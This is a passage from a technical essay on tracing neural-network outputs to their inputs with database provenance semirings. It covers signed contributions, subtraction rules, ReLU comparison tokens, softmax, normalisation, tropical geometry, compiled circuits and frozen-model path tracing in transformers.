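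*Different Differences in Semirings* (Suciu, 2024) considers the opposite direction, mapping semirings in which 1 + 1 = 1, such as the Boolean and Viterbi semirings, into a *ring*. A ring is a semiring where every element has a negative. A homomorphism would preserve 1 + 1 = 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides in the ring would give 1 = 0. This holds only in the ring with a single element, so these semirings have no homomorphism into any larger ring.

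The commutation theorem therefore implies that the result of any rule for turning signed numbers into truth values depends on when one applies the rule. For example, the rule "not equal to 0" turns the contributions 6 and −6 into "true or true", which is true, but it turns their sum, 0, into false. *Extending Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks using Semiring Annotations* (Groudiev, Saha and Maniu, 2025) uses thresholds to turn signed shares of a neuron's activation into Boolean values, so its results also depend on when the thresholds are applied.

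### Non-negative numbers and thresholds

If a network has no negative numbers, the rule "greater than 0" is a homomorphism from the non-negative reals to the Booleans, because a sum of non-negative numbers is positive exactly when at least one term is, and a product is positive exactly when both factors are. It is the only such homomorphism. Any homomorphism h must map every positive x to true, because h(x)·h(1/x) = h(1) = true.

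This rule is of little use in a dense network, where it would mark nearly every input as a source of nearly every output. A threshold above 0 would be more selective, but applying one is not a homomorphism. With a threshold of ½, 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 passes although neither term does, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 fails although both factors pass. For any other threshold τ above 0, two terms of ⅔τ are each below the threshold, but their sum is above it. Dropping small contributions can cause large errors. A hundred contributions of 0.02 add up to 2, but a record that drops every contribution below ½ lists no source for that 2.

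Restricting weights to non-negative numbers does not help with the other two semirings. Any homomorphism h into the Viterbi semiring must satisfy h(x)·h(1/x) = 1 for positive x, and neither factor can exceed 1, so h maps every positive number to 1 and loses all differences in size. No homomorphism exists from the non-negative reals to the counting semiring, because h(½) would have to be a whole number whose double is 1.

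### Boolean tokens erase signed sums

Annotated values keep the signs on the number side of ⊗, which might seem to leave the tokens free to take any values. But replacing them with true and false destroys the numbers too. Unsigned sums already suffer from this, since 4 and 2 become equal. With signed numbers the collapse is complete. Writing 1 for true,

1⊗x = (1 or 1)⊗x = 1⊗x + 1⊗x.

Adding 1⊗(−x) to both sides makes the left side 1⊗(x − x) = 0 and the right side 1⊗x, so 1⊗x = 0 for every x. The derivation uses only 1 + 1 = 1, which also holds for Viterbi confidences, so signed sums become 0 there too.

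Amsterdamer and colleagues call a semiring *compatible* with a kind of total if 1⊗m and 1⊗m′ are equal only when m and m′ are. They prove that a semiring with 1 + 1 = 1 can be compatible only with totals in which repeating a value makes no difference, which include the maximum but not the sum. Provenance polynomials are compatible with sums because they have a homomorphism to the whole numbers. The Boolean and Viterbi semirings have no such homomorphism, since it would turn 1 + 1 = 1 into 2 = 1.

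In practice, a deletion in a network must set each token to the whole number 0 or 1 instead of false or true. Users who want other annotations can keep counts alongside them. Amsterdamer and colleagues do this for security levels, in an example where a reader with top-secret clearance should see a total of 70 and a reader with secret clearance a total of 40. Using levels alone makes 70 and 40 equal, but combining levels with counts produces T⊗30 + S⊗40, which gives both totals. The combined semiring has a homomorphism to the whole numbers, so it also works for signed sums.

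### How databases subtract

Database queries that remove one table's rows from another need subtraction, which has several competing definitions. Suppose a row occurs 3 times in one table, 5 times in a second and 4 times in a third. The table below shows the results of subtracting the second count and adding the third, in both orders. For a neuron that receives contributions of 3, −5 and 4, the sum must be 2 in either order.

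| Definition of difference | 3 − 5 | (3 − 5) + 4 | (3 + 4) − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monus | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference through aggregation | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Integers | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs of positive and negative parts | (3, 5) | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |

Geerts and Poggi (2010), in *On database query languages for K-relations*, use addition to define a form of subtraction called monus. In their definition, a ≤ b means that a + c = b for some c, and the monus a ∸ b is the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c. For counts, this is a − b if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the surplus of 2 is lost before the 4 is added. The definition fails for signed numbers because some c always satisfies a + c = b, which makes every number "≤" every other and leaves no single smallest one.

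A ReLU neuron performs truncated subtraction (monus). If P is the total of its positive contributions and N the total size of its negative ones, it outputs P ∸ N. But the neuron truncates only once, after summing all the contributions, whereas a record that used monus for every negative weight would truncate at intermediate steps.

Monus can also give wrong results on symbolic records. It subtracts provenance polynomials coefficient by coefficient, so 5x ∸ 2x = 3x, but x ∸ y = x, which loses the token y. With one copy of each row, this record evaluates to 1, but the correct answer is 1 ∸ 1 = 0. Geerts and Poggi avoid the error by leaving ∸ in the record as a symbol to evaluate later. *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (Damásio, Analyti and Antoniou, 2012) applies such records to SPARQL, a query language for web data. One of its queries lists people's accounts, with the homepage of the account's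 provider where the data contain one. If the homepage fact is deleted, the account must stay in the answer without a homepage, and the symbolic record gives this result. ProvSQL also lets users supply a monus along with plus and times.

**Difference through aggregation.** Amsterdamer and colleagues use their treatment of totals to derive a different kind of subtraction. A row keeps its full annotation if the subtracted table doesn't contain that row, and disappears otherwise. In their example, a company removes the departments on a closure list. Department d₁ has two employees, with tokens t₁ and t₂, and its entry on the list has token t₄. The department's annotation after subtraction is (t₁ + t₂) multiplied by a factor that equals 1 if t₄ is 0, and 0 otherwise. Setting t₄ to 0 cancels the closure and restores t₁ + t₂. This rule suits closures, but as a model of negative weights it would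 let a contribution of −0.001 erase one of 100.

*Reconcilable Differences* (Green, Ives and Tannen, 2011) allows a row to occur a negative number of times. A deletion is then a row with count −1, and applying an update means adding it to the table. With tokens, the annotations become polynomials with integer coefficients. Real coefficients, as in 6p − 4q, work the same way. A ring is also a semiring, so the database theorems still hold. However, one can evaluate these polynomials only in other rings, which excludes the Boolean, counting and Viterbi semirings.

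Moving the signs onto the tokens is harmless for sums but turns every maximum into 0. The maximum of m and m is m, so k⊗m = k⊗m + k⊗m, and subtracting k⊗m from both sides gives 0 = k⊗m.

In *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) compared these three definitions using identities that hold for tables both with and without duplicates. They proved that no definition satisfies all the identities over every semiring. Monus violates a(b − c) = ab − ac for security levels, among other semirings. Difference through aggregation violates a + (b − a) = b + (a − b). Subtraction over the integers violates both this identity and 0 − a = 0.

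In a network, if 0 − a were 0, a negative weight would have no effect on a neuron whose other contributions were 0. A weighted sum must also satisfy a + (b − c) = (a + b) − c, so that the order of the terms doesn't matter, and the table shows that monus and aggregation fail this. Monus is still a reasonable choice for databases. Badia and colleagues defend it because SQL itself uses truncated subtraction when it counts duplicates. For signed weights, however, ordinary subtraction is the only one of the three definitions that predicts deletions correctly.

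### Keeping positive and negative parts apart

The pairs in the table come from a construction by Suciu that never carries out the subtraction. It represents a value by its positive part P and its negative part N, so −5 enters as (0, 5). Pairs add part by part and multiply by the usual rule for signs:

(P, N)(P′, N′) = (PP′ + NN′, PN′ + NP′).

These formulas contain only sums and products, so if the parts come from a commutative semiring, the pairs form one too, and the database theorems apply to them. One computes P − N at the end. Green and colleagues use the same idea for whole queries, and prove that with integer counts every query that uses subtraction is equivalent to a single difference of two positive queries.

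The two-layer example z = 3y − 2v + 5, with y = 2x₁ − x₂ and v = x₁ + x₂, had the record p⊗12 + q⊗(−20) + 1⊗5 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. Its separate parts are

P = p⊗18 + 1⊗5 and N = p⊗6 + q⊗20.

The output is 23 − 26 = −3, as before, but the pair also shows that x₁ contributes 18 through one neuron and −6 through the other. A source now stays in the record even when its contributions cancel exactly. For example, the input that reached an output with weights 2 and −2 now has the record (p⊗6, p⊗6).

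Applying "greater than 0" to each part of a pair gives a Boolean summary that satisfies the commutation property. The summary has four values: absent, positive, negative, and both. Suciu calls "both" "over specified". It spreads quickly, because adding anything to "both" gives "both", and so does multiplying it by anything except "absent". If a neuron has ten positive inputs and the signs of its weights are random, the chance that all the contributions have the same sign is 1 in 512. After one layer of such neurons, almost every neuron therefore has the value "both".

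Merging pairs with equal differences, such as (7, 5) and (2, 0), would restore ordinary subtraction and turn pairs of counts into the integers, but it would also merge all four pairs of Boolean values into one. For logical formulas, Grädel and Tannen represent negative information by giving each token x a partner x̄ with x·x̄ = 0. That rule suits a fact and its negation, which cannot both hold. In a network, writing −x₁ as x̄₁ would delete real contributions, because the product of 2x₁ and −x₁ would become 0 instead of −2x₁².

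Pairs add a modest amount of computation, since each neuron stores two numbers and each weight multiplies two numbers instead of one. Green and colleagues' difference of two positive queries can be exponentially longer than the original query when written out in full, but a network that stores its intermediate results avoids this growth.

Precision is a more serious problem. In a linear network with 100 neurons per layer and weights of 0.1 or −0.1 with random signs, cancellation keeps typical values at about the same size from layer to layer, while P + N grows tenfold per layer. With inputs around 1, P and N each reach about 50 million after eight layers. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits, so it cannot represent every whole number at that size, and P − N no longer recovers an output near 1.

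The split also depends on how the network arranges its arithmetic. The two layers that compute z are equivalent to the single weighted sum 4x₁ − 5x₂ + 5, for which P = p⊗12 + 1⊗5 and N = q⊗20. Both versions predict the same output whichever inputs are deleted, but x₁ has a negative part only in the two-layer version.

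## Activation functions, softmax and normalisation

Annotated values can include negative weights because the minus sign stays on the number side of ⊗. ReLU is harder to handle because its output depends on the sign of its input, and an annotated value such as p⊗2 + q⊗2 + 1⊗(−3) has no sign until p and q are assigned values. This example equals 1 if both sources are present and −1 if only one is.

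### Comparisons as tokens

Database queries run into this problem when they filter on a total. Amsterdamer and colleagues give the example of finding departments whose salaries add up to exactly 20. One department has two employees, who earn 20 and 10. Their rows carry the tokens r₁ and r₂, so the department's total is r₁⊗20 + r₂⊗10. The department belongs in the answer if only the first employee is present, but not if both are. Amsterdamer and colleagues prove that annotated values alone can't handle such filters, because any rule that gives the ordinary answers on ordinary tables breaks the commutation property.

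They fix this by adding the undecided comparison to the semiring as a new token, written [r₁⊗20 + r₂⊗10 = 1⊗20]. The query keeps the department and multiplies its annotation by this token. Once r₁ and r₂ have whole-number values, the token becomes 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. Until then, later steps of the query add and multiply it like any other token. Substituting values for r₁ and r₂ also replaces them inside the brackets, so the commutation property holds again. The construction also works for > and other comparisons.

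A further query might add up the totals that passed the filter. Each department then contributes its comparison token times its total. In the same example, bringing back one employee lowers this sum from 40 to 20, because the department's total is no longer 20. ReLU has the same form. For any annotated value a,

ReLU(a) = [a > 0]·a.

This record of the neuron is exact for every deletion, but it does not show which sources the output needs until someone works out when the comparison in the token is true.

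### Two neurons worked by hand

The table compares the true output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) with the output of a frozen model, which evaluates the gate's condition once, at the full input x₁ = x₂ = 2, and then holds the gate open.

| Inputs kept | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | True output | Gate held open |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| x₂ only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| neither | −3 | 0 | −3 |

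With the gate held open, the record gives a predicted output of −1 when one input is deleted, which a ReLU can never output. The neuron actually computes a logical AND, with output 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the polynomial pq describes it completely.

Applying ReLU to each term of the record doesn't work either. It would turn p⊗2 + q⊗2 + 1⊗(−3) into p⊗2 + q⊗2, which is 4 when both inputs are present.

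The second example is min(1, x₁ + x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. A ReLU network can compute this for non-negative inputs, because min(1, s) = s − ReLU(s − 1). The sum s has the record p + q. The ReLU term is 1 only if both inputs are present, so it is pq, and the output is

p + q − pq.

This is a logical OR, so the output is 1 if either input is present. For example, when a prompt states a person's birthplace twice, either statement is enough for the answer.

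No polynomial with natural-number coefficients gives these values. It would have to equal 1 when only p is present and 1 when only q is present, so it would be at least 2 when both are, since joint terms can only add to the total. An annotated value can include a minus sign, as in p⊗1 + q⊗1 + pq⊗(−1), but it is difficult to get to this expression from p + q.

Ordinary addition and multiplication can't express every activation function. Any expression built from a number a by adding, multiplying and using constants is a polynomial in a. ReLU(a) isn't a polynomial, because it is 0 for every negative a but nonzero for positive a, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is 0 everywhere.

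One can find a polynomial that works for a single input. Under deletions, the sum a in the first example takes only the values −3, −1 and 1, and (a + 3)(a + 1)/8 turns these into 0, 0 and 1 as required. Substituting a = 2p + 2q − 3 and replacing p² with p and q² with q gives pq. But constructing this polynomial requires knowing every value a can take, which means first working out the result of every deletion.

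### An exact polynomial with up to 2ⁿ terms

An exact polynomial over deletions always exists, whatever the network computes. Let f(T) be the output when only the sources in T are present. The coefficient for a set S of sources is the sum of f(T) over all subsets T of S, with a minus sign whenever S contains an odd number of sources that are not in T. In the OR example, the coefficient of pq is

f(both) − f(x₁) − f(x₂) + f(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

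With n sources there are 2ⁿ coefficients, and this formula needs the output for all 2ⁿ subsets. The coefficients completely summarise the deletion experiments, but computing them this way still requires running every experiment.

Some long polynomials can be written in a short form. If n inputs all equal 1, then min(1, x₁ + … + xₙ) expands to a polynomial with 2ⁿ − 1 non-zero coefficients, but it also equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Thresholds on unequal contributions need not factor this way.

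Even finding out whether the polynomial is zero can be hard. Suppose s is a sum of whole-number contributions and c is a whole-number target. Then

ReLU(s − c + 1) − 2·ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(s − c − 1)

is 1 if s = c and 0 otherwise. To find out whether any deletion makes this output non-zero, one has to find out whether some of the contributions add up to exactly c. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Three ReLUs are enough to produce it.

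### Comparisons inside comparisons

In a deeper network, the comparison tokens of one layer appear inside those of the next. Keep x₁ = x₂ = 2, let h be the first neuron above, and add a neuron k = ReLU(x₁ − 1). Their comparison tokens are

G = [p⊗2 + q⊗2 + 1⊗(−3) > 0] and H = [p⊗2 + 1⊗(−1) > 0].

A neuron in the next layer computes z = ReLU(k − 2h). The value inside this ReLU has the record

b = H·(p⊗2 + 1⊗(−1)) + G·(p⊗(−4) + q⊗(−4) + 1⊗6),

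and z = [b > 0]·b. The outer comparison contains both inner ones, and each inner token also multiplies one of the inner values. With both inputs present, k = 1 and h = 1, so b = −1 and z = 0. Deleting x₂ closes G, which leaves b = 1 and z = 1. Over all deletions, z equals p − pq, which means "x₁ and not x₂". A method that drops a neuron from the record because its output is 0 would miss this effect.

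These records grow quickly when written out in full. Each neuron's record contains every record from the layer below twice, once inside the comparison and once outside it. With 100 neurons per layer, each new layer makes the expression about 200 times longer. Amsterdamer and colleagues guarantee that records grow only polynomially with the size of the database for a fixed query, but a deeper network corresponds to a longer query.

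As with bilinear networks, the provenance record is about the same size as the network if shared parts are stored once. This includes one comparison token per neuron. However, evaluating a deletion still takes as much computation as rerunning the network.

### Giving a comparison a value

Comparison tokens can be resolved when the other tokens are replaced by whole numbers, but they can remain unresolved symbols when the replacements are Boolean functions or confidences. In 2025, Sen and colleagues still saw no clear semantics for nested totals in arbitrary semirings. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026) provide one for filters on a total in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, using the truncated subtraction ∸ from databases.

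The "possible worlds" are the non-empty sets of rows that might be present. The annotation of a world is the product of the tokens in it, times 1 ∸ (the sum of the tokens outside it). The comparison's value is the sum of the annotations of all worlds in which it is true. For example, if three rows have the values 3, 2 and 2 and the tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the condition is that the total is at least 5, then the condition is true in the worlds that contain the first row and at least one of the others. With Boolean functions as annotations, the sum simplifies to "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)".

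The same calculation gives pq for the gate of the AND neuron. For the condition x₁ + x₂ > 0 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, it gives p(1 ∸ q) + q(1 ∸ p) + pq. As a Boolean function, this is correctly "p or q". With provenance polynomials, monus works coefficient by coefficient, so 1 ∸ q is 1 and the value becomes p + q + pq. This equals 3 when both inputs are present, although an open gate should count as 1.

Sen and colleagues prove that their semantics commutes with homomorphisms that also preserve monus and the operation that marks whether a group exists. But it has three limits for neural networks:

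- It excludes rings, so the annotations can't be polynomials with negative coefficients.
- In general it has to go through up to 2ⁿ worlds. In a test on 239,377 images, where each query counted detected objects, no group had more than 13 objects and tracking took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. A neuron may have thousands of inputs.
- It rejects queries that compute totals of totals, and the second layer of a network does exactly that.

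Feng, Glavic and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds*, compute bounds instead of exact answers. They store each uncertain value as a best guess with a lower and an upper bound, such as an average infection rate of 8.5% that must lie between 6% and 12%. The bounds stay valid through any number of nested totals and comparisons, and computing them takes polynomial time.

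In the network above, such bounds would put both k and h between 0 and 1, so k − 2h would lie between −2 and 1. The true minimum is −1, because h can be 1 only when k is also 1. Bounds don't capture such dependencies between values, and they don't identify the source responsible for a change. They can still prove useful facts, such as that a gate stays open under every deletion.

### Softmax

The function that turns attention scores into weights is called softmax. If position i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

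e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ).

The exponentials are manageable for deletions, where p can only be 0 or 1. In that case e^(ps) = 1 + p(e^s − 1), since both sides are 1 when p = 0 and e^s when p = 1. Exponentials turn sums into products, so the exponential of a score with several terms is a product of such factors. This product is exact and short, although multiplying it out can again give 2ⁿ terms. The identity does not hold for partial changes such as p = ½.

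Division is the more serious obstacle because a semiring doesn't have it. Suppose an attention head looks at two positions. Their exponentiated scores are 3 and 1, so their weights are ¾ and ¼, and they carry the values 4 and 8. The output is (3·4 + 1·8)/(3 + 1) = 5. Removing a position completely gives the record

(p⊗12 + q⊗8) / (p⊗3 + q⊗1).

Setting a position's score and value to 0 still leaves it with part of the softmax weight, because e⁰ = 1.

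| Positions kept | Position removed | Score and value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| both | 5 | 5 |
| first only | 4 | 3 |
| second only | 8 | 4 |
| neither | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

Every position contributes to the denominator, so deleting any position changes the weights of the rest. In the middle column, deleting the second position raises the first one's weight from ¾ to 1. If we define the output as 0 when nothing remains, the exact polynomial is p⊗4 + q⊗8 + pq⊗(−7). With n positions, the polynomial can have a term for every non-empty set of positions.

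Amsterdamer and colleagues note that databases can postpone the division in an average by tracking the sum and count separately and dividing at the end. One can also track the numerator and denominator of softmax separately, because adding and multiplying fractions requires only sums and products of their numerators and denominators. Adding the outputs of 12 heads this way produces a denominator with 12 factors, each involving every position. The next attention layer then puts these fractions into exponentials, so the result is no longer a fraction of polynomials.

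### Layer normalisation

Many networks also rescale the list of numbers at each position before passing it on. Layer normalisation subtracts the list's mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a fixed scale and shift. The algebra handles the mean subtraction and the variance exactly, because the first is linear and the second is a polynomial, but it doesn't include the square root or the division.

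A list of two numbers shows the effect. Suppose one component adds (2, 0) to the list and another adds (4, 0). The total is (6, 0), with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, so normalisation produces (1, −1). Deleting either component leaves (4, 0) or (2, 0), and both also normalise to (1, −1). If both are missing, the list is all zeros, and the output is 0 because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by 0. Apart from the effect of that constant, the record of the first entry is p + q − pq, the same OR as before, although the components were only added and the network contains no ReLU.

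Batch normalisation doesn't cause this problem after training, because it then divides by fixed constants and is just another linear step. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) absorbs it into each neuron's threshold when analysing networks with binary neurons.

### A semiring in which plus is the maximum

Another way to accommodate ReLU is to change the semiring. In the tropical semiring, "plus" means taking the larger of two values and "times" means ordinary addition. Its additive identity is −∞ and its multiplicative identity is the number 0. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) writes ReLU(x) as 0 ⊕ x, where ⊕ is the tropical plus. Multiplying by a positive whole-number weight is repeated tropical multiplication, so 2x₁ is x₁ "times" x₁.

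Negative weights require tropical division, which is ordinary subtraction. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, postpone it by storing two tropical polynomials F and G for each neuron, whose difference F − G is the neuron's output. They split the weight matrix into a positive part A₊ and a negative part A₋, so that A = A₊ − A₋. For a ReLU layer with constants b, the new pair is

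G′ = A₊G + A₋F and F′ = max(A₊F + A₋G + b, G′).

For example, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) becomes max(2x₁, x₂) − x₂. This keeps the positive and negative parts separate, as with signed sums, but also uses a maximum.

ReLU networks with integer weights provably compute exactly the tropical rational functions. The restriction to integers is mild, because fractions can approximate real weights as closely as needed, and multiplying by a common denominator turns them into integers. *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) states the equivalence between ReLU networks and tropical rational functions.

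Zhang, Naitzat and Lim use this description to bound the number of flat pieces that make up the function. With two inputs and three hidden layers of 10 neurons each, the bound is 56³ = 175,616. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) describes the boundary between two classes as the points where the two tropical polynomials are equal. The applications in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) include finding which different weights produce the same function.

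The variables stand for the inputs' values, not their presence, so none of this attributes an output to its sources. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, the larger term in max(2x₁, x₂) is 2x₁, so the function is locally 2x₁ − x₂. This is the formula with the gate held open, and it fails when a deletion changes which term is larger. Setting a variable to the semiring's 0, which is −∞, doesn't delete the input either, because for x₂ = −∞ the formula gives 6 − (−∞) instead of 6.

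Tokens have to be added separately. An input of 3 that becomes 0 when absent can be written as 1⊗0 ⊕ p⊗3, meaning the larger of 0 and, if p is present, 3. Boolean tokens are sufficient here because, unlike sums, maxima are compatible with them. The two parts of ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) are then

F = 1⊗0 ⊕ p⊗6 ⊕ q⊗4 and G = 1⊗0 ⊕ q⊗4.

The difference F − G is 2 with both inputs, 6 with only x₁, and 0 in the other two cases, as in the network. The AND neuron becomes 1⊗0 ⊕ pq⊗1.

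Switching to the tropical semiring lets the algebra express ReLU, but makes some previously easy operations difficult or impossible. A sum of 20 positive inputs has 20 terms as an ordinary annotated value but can have over a million in tropical form, because each subset of the inputs has its own total. The algebra can no longer express products of two input-dependent numbers, as in bilinear layers and attention scores, because tropical multiplication is ordinary addition. It also cannot express softmax, sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, which are not piecewise linear. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim allow softmax only as a final scoring step after the network.

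### Networks compiled to Boolean circuits

If every input and every neuron is either 0 or 1, the whole network is a Boolean function, and software can sometimes compile it into an exact circuit. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, did this for networks whose neurons output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. One of their neurons outputs 1 when

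1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

This neuron is equivalent to "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". The method compiles each neuron, connects the results as in the network, and then rearranges them into a circuit where the parts joined by an "and" share no inputs and at most one part of an "or" is true at a time. After a small adjustment that makes the parts of each "or" contain the same inputs, one can count the input combinations that produce a given answer in a single pass, by replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition.

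Their main example distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The network was 98.74% accurate, and its circuit had only 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges, although there are 2²⁵⁶ possible images. If black stands for a missing pixel, setting a white pixel's variable to 0 deletes it, so the same circuit gives the network's output for every deletion from every image. The circuit contains negations, so it is Boolean provenance and not a provenance polynomial.

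The circuit also showed that, for one image of a zero, three white pixels fixed the network's answer whatever the values of the other 253. Shi and colleagues set the other pixels to make the image look like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

The size of such circuits depends heavily on the weights. A neuron with n inputs may need on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. With integer weights, the number of nodes is at most proportional to n times W, where W is the total size of the weights and the threshold. For a single neuron with 256 inputs, rounding the weights to two digits kept accuracy at 98.6%, but with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

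*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) used a compiled circuit to compute attribution scores for a network that predicted whether houses in a district were expensive. The network had 13 yes-or-no inputs and 13 hidden neurons. Compilation took 1.3 hours and produced a circuit with 18,671 nodes. Computing exact Shapley-based scores for 100 districts then took 4.2 minutes with the circuit, compared with 7.7 hours using the network directly. However, the example is so small that a table of the network's outputs for all 8,192 possible cases would have had fewer rows than the circuit had nodes.

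The hardness in the subset-sum example also occurs in larger networks. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a binarized network output a chosen answer. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, computing exact Shapley scores for binarized networks is hard even if they have few layers, but takes polynomial time if their width is fixed.

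Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, answer more queries than earlier methods by leaving the comparisons unexpanded. Translating a few hundred neurons into elementary logical clauses can produce millions of variables and clauses. Their solver instead keeps each neuron as a single rule, "y is true exactly when this sum reaches the threshold", which amounts to a named comparison token. On a robustness benchmark, it gave answers with checkable proofs for 99% of the queries that required proving no counterexample exists, and for 86% of those that required counting counterexamples. The best earlier methods managed 62% and 4%. But the counts are approximate, and the solver has to start again for each new query, whereas a compiled circuit can be reused.

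## Tracing through components with the nonlinear parts held fixed

Evaluating a network's exact record takes about as much computation as running the network itself, so many current methods for tracing language models use a frozen model instead. They run the network once on the input of interest, note which gates opened, how each attention head spread its weight over the text, and what each normalisation step divided by, and then treat these values as constants. The rest of the computation is linear, so the output is a sum over paths through the network, each contributing the product of the weights along it.

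*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the following replacements for the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. RMSNorm is layer normalisation without the mean subtraction. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1, where ReLU multiplies by either 0 or 1.

| Operation | Formula | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
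| RMSNorm | xᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²) | the denominator |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | Σₖ Aₖvₖ | the attention weights Aₖ |

In the notation for comparisons, a ReLU neuron with input a has the exact record [a > 0]·a. Freezing evaluates the comparison with every token set to 1 but leaves the tokens in the second factor as symbols. A homomorphism must give a token the same value wherever it occurs, so freezing isn't one, and the commutation property doesn't cover it. The frozen record is guaranteed to match the network only if no tokens are deleted or the deletion leaves all the frozen numbers unchanged. The AND neuron doesn't meet this condition, and its frozen record predicted an impossible output of −1.

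### A two-layer network by hand

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, keep a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Every attention head and MLP layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. A value can therefore pass through a component or bypass it, which creates different paths through the network.

In a toy version, the list at each position has only one number. The text has two words, with the numbers 4 (token p) and −2 (token q). The output is the number at the second position after two layers:

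- Layer 1 has one attention head, with token a. On this input it gives each word a weight of ½ and multiplies the weighted sum by 4.
- Layer 2 has one neuron, with token n. It applies ReLU to the number at the second position and adds three times the result to the stream.

After the first layer, the second position holds

q⊗(−2) + ap⊗8 + aq⊗(−4),

which equals 2. This is positive, so the neuron's gate is open. With the gate and the attention weights held fixed, the neuron adds n⊗3 times the same expression, and the output is 8. The six terms of its record form four paths.

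| Path | Terms | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | q⊗(−2) | −2 |
| Head only | ap⊗8 + aq⊗(−4) | 4 |
| Neuron only | nq⊗(−6) | −6 |
| Head, then neuron | anp⊗24 + anq⊗(−12) | 12 |

The head contributes 4 directly and 12 through the neuron, so the frozen record predicts that deleting the head lowers the output by 16, from 8 to −8. The next table compares these predictions with results from the real network, which recomputes its gate and attention weights after each deletion.

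| Deleted | Frozen record | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | 8 |
| neuron | 2 | 2 |
| head | −8 | −2 |
| head and neuron | −2 | −2 |
| first word | −24 | −10 |

The prediction for the neuron is exact because nothing nonlinear comes after it. Deleting the head makes the neuron's input negative and closes the gate. Removing the first word also closes the gate and shifts all of the head's attention to the second word.

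### Counting the paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this expansion to take apart small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers. They justify freezing with a thought experiment. Run the model once and save every head's attention pattern, then run it again with the saved patterns forced into place. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the words. For two layers it is

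logits = W_U (I + Σh₂) (I + Σh₁) W_E x.

W_E turns words into lists of numbers, and W_U turns the final list into logits, which are scores for each possible next word. The identity map I passes the stream on unchanged. Each h₁ or h₂ is the linear map that a first- or second-layer head applies once its attention pattern is fixed. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path.

At each layer, a path can either bypass the layer or go through one of its H heads, so L layers have (1 + H)^L paths. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already decomposed attention networks into paths, counting the H^L paths that choose one head in each layer. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 169 paths, of which one is direct, 24 use one head and 144 use two. With 12 such layers, there are about 23 trillion paths.

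A path through two heads behaves like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns.

They also measured how much the longer paths matter without listing them. They saved the attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed, saving the heads' outputs without adding them to the residual stream. In each later run, they added the outputs saved in the previous run, which included paths through one more head. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measured how much the newly included paths helped. In a two-layer model, the paths through two heads had only a small effect. Each run effectively discards products of more than a certain number of head tokens. This rule preserves sums and products, as the dual-number arithmetic does.

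### Attribution graphs

The expansion stops at MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because Elhage and colleagues could not linearise their activation function in the same way. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get past this obstacle by training a substitute for the MLP layers. They work at the AI company Anthropic and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they build an attribution graph in four steps:

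1. They train a "cross-layer transcoder", a network of up to 30 million units called features. Each feature reads the stream at one layer, stays at 0 unless its input passes a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the original MLP outputs with few active features. The original model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder is the replacement model.
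2. They adapt the replacement model to the prompt by freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder got wrong as a constant, called an error node. On this prompt, the adapted model matches the original's outputs exactly.
3. They draw an edge from each source s to each later feature or output t that it affects directly. The edge has the value aₛ·w, where aₛ is the activation of s, and w is a sum over all paths from s to t that pass through no other feature. Each step of a path either leaves the stream unchanged or multiplies it by an attention weight and a head's matrix, and the path's weight is the product of its steps.
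4. They prune nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500.

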